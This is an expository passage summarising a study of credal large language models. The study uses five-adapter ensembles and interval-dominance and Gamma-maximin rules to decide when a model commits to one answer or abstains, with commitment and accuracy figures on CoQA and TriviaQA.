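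*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) measures how often a cautious rule leads to inaction. In this study, a model commits when it gives a single answer to a question. It doesn't bind its future acts, and nobody reacts to what it does, so the results are more relevant to abstention than to bargaining.

The experiment used three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, trained on the same data with different settings to represent several reasonable ways of training the model. Each adapter assigns its own probabilities to the possible answers, and the credal set contains these five distributions and all mixtures of them.

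The decision rule is interval dominance. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The model discards an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. It commits if exactly one answer is left, and otherwise presents all remaining answers. In Chicken, this strict comparison of one option's worst case with another's best fails to discard flexible on the wide set, even though conditional is better under every prior.

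On multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73% to 91% of the time, and 90% to 98% of those answers were right. Free-form questions are harder because the model can't list every possible answer. The researchers grouped the listed answers by meaning and added the total probability of the unlisted ones to every upper probability. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Questions | Committed | Right when committed | Best answer right, all questions |
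|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, about a passage | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, with the wrong passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The models mostly committed when they could answer the question, and committed far less often when the researchers replaced the passage. When they did commit with the wrong passage, their answers were wrong at least two thirds of the time. These cases are few (nine of 250 questions for two of the models), but they show that the adapters can agree on a wrong answer. The adapters share an underlying model and can share its mistakes, just as all the priors in a credal set can omit the same possibility.

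The opposite failure occurred on TriviaQA with a passage, where the models almost never committed even though the best answer was usually right. The rule could not exclude competing answers because the adapters formatted their answers differently and the search left about 80% of the probability on answers it never wrote out.

Some disagreement is only about wording. In one example, the model reads about the special holiday meals that families prepare for Diwali and has to say what they make. The adapters gave the word "special" anywhere from a 3% to a 94% chance of coming first, largely because some gave more probability to the capitalised form. The model couldn't commit when answers were compared by their first word. When the researchers grouped the answers by meaning, every adapter gave the same answer a probability of at least 78%, and the model committed to it. An agent whose priors disagree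 about its commitments should check whether it has listed the same commitment twice in different words.

Manchingal and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed list of answers, adding an adapter never removes an answer from the surviving set. In one test, a model could commit to a first word on 39% of 500 questions with two adapters, but only 27% with five. The commitment rate can rise if the list changes. Adding a third adapter to another model raised the share of questions on which it committed to a meaning from 45% to 54%, because the new adapter changed which answers the search found and how it grouped them.

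They also tried Gamma-maximin, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −κ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this rule, the model commits if the answer's lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). Raising κ from 0.5 to 4 cut the share of CoQA questions that one model answered from 54% to 16%, and raised its accuracy on those it answered from 93% to 100%. At κ = 1, the rule agreed with interval dominance on at least 98% of the questions in every test. The two are close because, if every adapter gives one answer a probability above one half, every adapter must give each other answer less than one half, so the first answer also wins under interval dominance.

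All of these figures are calculated with no penalty for declining to answer. If the penalty were 0.5, then at κ = 1 the model would need a lower probability of 0.25 to commit, instead of 0.5.
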